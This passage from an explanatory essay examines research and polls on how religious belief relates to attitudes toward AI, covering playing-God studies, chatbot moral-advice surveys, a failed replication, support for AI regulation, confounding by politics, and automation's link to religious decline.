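The questionnaire predicts some behaviour. In one of Waytz and Young's studies, 304 Americans decided how to fund several government agencies. People with higher scores gave less to the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, and more to the Department of Defense. The standardised effects, which can be read much like correlations, were -0.30 and 0.21 respectively. Politics, religiosity and belief in God did not account for the lower science funding, but they did affect the defence result. In another study, 275 people could keep a 30-cent bonus or give some of it away, and those with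 higher scores gave less to stem cell research, though the effect was smaller (-0.13).

Waytz and Young asked 365 Americans about drones that autonomously fire missiles at enemy targets. The more strongly people thought that using such drones was playing God, the less acceptable they found it, with a correlation of -0.25. The correlations were stronger for genetically modified food (-0.45) and childhood vaccines (-0.43). Belief that something is playing God therefore seems less closely linked to condemning autonomous weapons than to condemning vaccines, although churches have been more critical of the weapons. People may object to autonomous weapons for many reasons unrelated to playing God, such as the risk of killing the wrong person.

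Waytz and Young accept that causation could run in either direction. Someone who already dislikes stem cell research may call it "playing God" because that sounds better than saying they dislike it.

They also found that people saw more playing God in a new scientific practice than in an established one, and judged the new one less acceptable. Reminding people of an existing case of playing God reduced their concern about scientific practices. The aversion seems to wear off as people get used to things, even though the teaching that only God creates life does not change. Doctrine may therefore not keep the public wary of AI, since hundreds of millions of people now use a chatbot every week.

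### Why religious people ask chatbots for moral advice

Zheng et al. surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and 347 that September, and found that people who prayed and attended services more often also tended to seek moral advice from AI chatbots more often. Respondents rated how often they did each on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more), and Zheng et al. averaged the prayer and attendance ratings to measure religious behaviour. The correlations between religious behaviour and advice-seeking were 0.31 and 0.33. The larger correlation means that religious behaviour accounts for roughly 11 per cent of the variation in advice-seeking.

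The link is modest but not trivial. In both surveys, after adjustment for age, education, income, social status and politics, people who scored one point higher on religious behaviour scored about 0.3 points higher on asking chatbots. The link was weaker for self-described religiousness (0.21 and 0.27).

Zheng et al. then looked for mediators, and theirs can be followed with a little arithmetic. They asked about advice from thirteen other sources, leaving out chatbots, religious sources and people's own reflection. In the first survey, each extra point of religious behaviour went with 0.256 more points of asking these other sources. Each extra point of asking other sources went with 0.882 more points of asking a chatbot. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through a general habit of asking:

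0.256 × 0.882 ≈ 0.226

The total link was about 0.32, and the general habit accounted for roughly 70 per cent of it. Another 0.067 came through a belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral matters. Religious behaviour itself accounted for only 0.026, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the second survey, the general habit accounted for a little under half of the link, and a small direct link of 0.106 remained.

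So religious people mostly ask chatbots for moral advice because they seek more moral advice in general. In the second survey, the link between religion and asking chatbots was stronger among people who had more sources of advice available, which also suggests that they were using chatbots alongside their other advisers, not replacing them. That pattern did not appear when the researchers measured religion by how people described themselves, or when they asked how interested people were in advice instead of how often they sought it.

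The belief that chatbots have moral authority is the mediator that sounds most alarming to a theologian, but it has the weaker evidence of the two. Religious behaviour was associated with that belief in both surveys, but in the second the association shrank by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero after adjustment for age, education, income, social status and politics.

Religious people were also slightly more inclined to see chatbots as humanlike. In the second survey the standardised effect was about 0.22, or about 5 per cent of the variation. This runs against the teaching of Leo, the Southern Baptists and most rabbis, who insist that a machine is nothing like a person. Zheng et al. suggest that religion may train people to detect minds they can't see. If so, a habit that helps someone pray could also make her slightly more likely to feel that a chatbot is listening.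 But seeing chatbots as humanlike did not explain any more of the advice-seeking once the model included the other mediators.

A believer can ask a chatbot for advice without disobeying any of the statements. The American evangelicals said in 2019 that AI may inform moral reasoning, and objected only to people handing over their moral responsibility to it. The surveys measured how often people asked for advice, not whether they followed it.

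The religious respondents in these surveys were also mostly Christian. About 57 per cent of the second sample were Christians and 30 per cent were atheists or agnostics, so Zheng et al. could compare believers with non-believers, which the American half of *God or the Machine?* could not do. But each sample included only four Muslims and four Jews, far too few to support any conclusions about Islamic or Jewish teaching.

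### An experiment that did not hold up

Surveys taken at a single time can't show that religion causes people's attitudes to AI. Experiments can, because randomly assigning people to think about God or about something else makes the two groups otherwise alike on average.

Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, ran eight experiments on AI recommendations with 2,462 people. The choices included romantic partners, according to Duke University's Fuqua School of Business. After thinking about God, people were more willing to accept the AI's recommendations and relied less on human recommenders. Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them how fallible humans are. They found no support for the alternative explanation that God and AI simply seem mysterious in the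 same way. They also reported a matching pattern among 53,563 people in 21 countries who could use "robo-advisors", services that invest money by algorithm.

The explanation is clever and has a theological point in it. Churches usually take human smallness before God as a reason for humility about technology, and here it pushed people towards the machine. (A theologian could object that fallible humans built the machine too.)

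A year later Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five original experiments that had run online, closely following the original procedures, and found almost no effect. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in a public atlas of repeated studies, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four repeated experiments and records the replication as failed. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation.

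Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, proposed that the effect may depend on whether participants properly carried out the task of thinking about God and on what they thought of AI beforehand. Both conditions are reasonable, since people online do skimp on such tasks and opinions of AI had shifted a great deal after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Moore and colleagues could not explain why the effects had failed to appear, and they did not repeat three of the eight experiments. But if the effect needs attentive participants with the right prior opinion, it can't support the broad claim that religion makes people trust AI. The robo-advisor data can't support that claim either, because they are observational and countries that differ in religion also differ in banking.

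The field now has only correlations, because the experiments were its only evidence that thinking about God, by itself, changed what people would accept from a machine.

### Support for laws and a pause

Whether people fear AI or regularly consult it does not show what AI laws they want. Frequent flyers, for example, are comfortable on planes and may want strict safety rules because they fly so much.

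Pollsters ask about AI policy, but their headline figures usually combine believers and non-believers. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, about four weeks after the Vatican released Leo's encyclical. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 per cent were comfortable. People were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical work if a human reviews it. They were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims.

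Leo would approve of that ranking, since he worries about algorithms that decide who deserves a benefit. But a secular patient who wants her claim paid has an obvious reason to share it. Pew also found that young adults had grown more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI would do for patients' health. Young Americans are the least religious age group, so religious belief is very unlikely to explain this rise in pessimism.

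Support for stronger measures was also widespread that autumn. Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Letter*, a column for the Catholic agency OSV News, describes a Politico poll in which more American adults wanted to pause AI development than opposed a pause or were undecided, whatever their political leanings. A majority saw a real risk that AI could destroy humanity. In a CNN poll, 71 per cent said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI development. None of the figures she gives is for Catholics specifically.

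Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025) reports that 73 per cent of the roughly 5,000 Americans surveyed by Pew wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Respondents largely welcomed AI for forecasting the weather and fighting fraud, but not for deciding how to govern the country. This resembles the evangelical doctrine of dominion, with machines as helpers and humans in charge. But it is also common sense to many people who have never read Genesis, so a national total can't show whether religious belief explains the answers.

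Religious people can be readier than others to ask AI for moral advice even though 73 per cent of the country reject its advice on faith. The two questions differ, and a believer can find a chatbot useful for deciding whether to lend money to her brother but not for learning whether God hears her. The 73 per cent also describes the whole country, and most of the country can reject something that a minority of believers does quite often.

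No pollster appears to have published a comparison of Catholics' views of AI before and after the encyclical. Even a survey that found strong Catholic support for regulation in June 2026 would not show that Leo had persuaded anybody, because Catholics may have felt that way in April. A fair test would take the change among Catholics and subtract the change among everyone else. Suppose, to invent some figures, that support for strict rules rose from 60 to 70 per cent among Catholics and from 58 to 66 per cent among other people over the same months. The general rise was 8 points, so the most one could credit to the encyclical would be

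(70 - 60) - (66 - 58) = 2 points

An effect of that size would be hard to detect. About a fifth of American adults are Catholic, so Pew's June survey probably reached about 700 Catholics. The margin of error for a group that size is at least 4 points.

Pew's earlier work on human enhancement is the best sign that religion can matter to views of technology. In 2016, Pew asked more than 4,700 Americans about editing babies' genes to reduce the risk of disease, implanting chips in the brain to improve concentration, and giving people synthetic blood to increase their strength. Highly religious people tended to say these enhancements would meddle with nature and cross a line, while the least religious tended to say they were no different from other ways humans have tried to better themselves.

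That gap fits what the churches teach. Leo and the evangelical signatories both object more sharply to enhancing people than to building machines, because enhancement changes the body and mind of a creature that God made, and a chatbot does not alter its user in that way. One might therefore expect a smaller religious divide over AI than over brain chips, and the divide over AI might widen if companies start selling AI implants for the brain. But Pew's question about enhancement was worded in terms of meddling with nature, which may have prompted believers to give the answer their tradition teaches. Most questions about AI regulation do not include such wording.

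### How politics can look like religion

If a pollster published support for a pause by religion, readers would still need to know how people vote. Suppose, using invented figures, that everyone belongs to one of two parties, and that a pause has the support of 60 per cent of party A and 40 per cent of party B. Within each party, religion makes no difference to people's views. If 70 per cent of religious people belong to party B, against 30 per cent of other people, then 46 per cent of religious people would back a pause, against 54 per cent of others.

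| | In party A (60% back a pause) | In party B (40% back a pause) | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious people | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46% |
| Other people | 70% | 30% | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54% |

A headline that religious people are 8 points less likely to want a pause would be accurate, even though religion would have had no effect. Party membership is a *confounder* here, meaning that it goes with both religion and the opinion and so creates a link between them.

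The size of the false gap is the difference in party membership multiplied by the difference between the parties' views:

0.4 × 20 points = 8 points

The Politico poll suggests that Americans' views of a pause did not depend much on party in September 2026. If the parties differed by only 5 points, the same split in membership would produce a false gap of 2 points, which few surveys could detect. The false gap could grow, however, because people who haven't thought much about a subject often take their opinion from their party. President Trump called AI safety fears a hoax that same month, and a New York Times/Siena poll that Scanlon also describes found that fewer than 1 per cent of voters considered AI or data centres the most important issue in deciding their vote.

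Politics can also hide a real effect of religion. If, in the same invented parties, religion made people 8 points more likely to back a pause, 68 per cent of believers in party A and 48 per cent in party B would support one. Overall support among believers would then be 0.3 × 68 + 0.7 × 48 = 54 per cent, the same as among everyone else. A poll that compared only these totals would miss the effect of religion in both parties.

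American religious groups differ in their party preferences, which is another reason not to treat believers as one group. *Religious Groups Differ Widely in Their 2026 Midterm Preferences* (Smith, 2026) reports that white evangelical Protestants and white Catholics favoured Republicans, while other religious groups were split or leaned Democratic. A survey of religious Americans that included many white evangelicals could therefore find quite different attitudes to AI from one that included many Black Protestants, even if both groups believed the same things about creation.

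Political outlook may also account for some of the fear. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 study of uses such as driverless cars and automated medical diagnosis, linked conservative views with dislike of AI. Religious Americans are more conservative than others on average, so some of what looks like religious unease in surveys could come from conservatism, unless the researchers adjusted for politics, as Zheng et al. did.

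Adjusting for politics can hide part of religion's effect, because politics may be a mediator as well as a confounder. A woman might become a Republican because of her church's teaching on abortion and later pick up her opinion of AI from Republican politicians. Her religion has then affected her view of AI through her party, and adjusting for party removes that effect from the results. Without the adjustment, it appears as an effect of religion, and readers may wrongly assume that it came from what Genesis teaches about the image of God. A single survey can't show whether her faith or her politics came first.

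It is harder to test whether belief in the doctrine of creation predicts attitudes to AI than whether religion in general does, because a researcher would have to ask the same people about their specific beliefs, worship, politics and views on pausing AI development.

### When AI affects religion

The influence could also run the other way, with automation changing how religious people are. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) argue that it does in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*. Jackson also led the study of the robot preacher in Kyoto, and his co-author Adam Waytz helped to devise the playing-God questionnaire.

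They reason that religion is partly practical. People pray more when they are ill or short of money, and in many societies they have asked shamans to predict the weather or choose a cure. If a machine can do these jobs, people may turn to religion for them less often. The researchers think automation differs from earlier technology, which they admit did not end religion, because it seems to lift ordinary human limits. After a day-long seminar on AI, 76 business executives were more inclined to think that automation lets people break the laws of nature.

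The researchers first compared 68 countries from 2006 to 2019, using surveys of more than two million people and counts of industrial robots. The share of people who called religion an important part of their daily life fell by about 3 per cent per decade in countries with many robots and hardly changed in countries with few. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for wealth, population, mobile phones and access to electricity. It did not depend on Muslim-majority countries, which had few robots and little religious decline.

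The researchers found the same pattern inside the United States. Across 110 metropolitan areas, religion declined by about 3 per cent per decade where the number of robots had grown fastest, and showed no reliable change where it had grown slowly. But a city can gain robots and become less religious without robots causing anyone to lose faith, for instance if young secular workers move in. So the researchers also followed 69,021 New Zealanders over eleven years and studied employees of an Indonesian organisation as it adopted AI. In both studies, people with more exposure to AI at work tended to become less religious.

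This is better evidence of causal direction than a single survey because it tracks change over time. It still isn't proof, since people who take jobs with AI may already be drifting from religion. Findings about welding robots in car factories also may not apply to chatbots that discuss the Psalms. The effects are small compared with the many other reasons people stop believing.

But if the researchers are even partly right, the Chilean survey may not show that religion makes people fear AI. Chile is among the countries where the non-religious share of the population has risen by more than ten per cent in a decade. A clerk in Santiago might start using AI at work, find it less frightening than she expected, and over the years also stop going to Mass. Her cousin on a farm, who never uses AI, might stay nervous about it and stay devout. A survey of both women would find that the religious cousin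 fears AI more, even though her religion did not cause her fear.

Surveys that follow the same people can separate these possibilities if they measure both religious belief and opinions on AI. The New Zealand data record who lost belief in God and who worked with AI. A question in each wave about whether the government should restrict AI would show whether people's opinions changed before or after their faith did.
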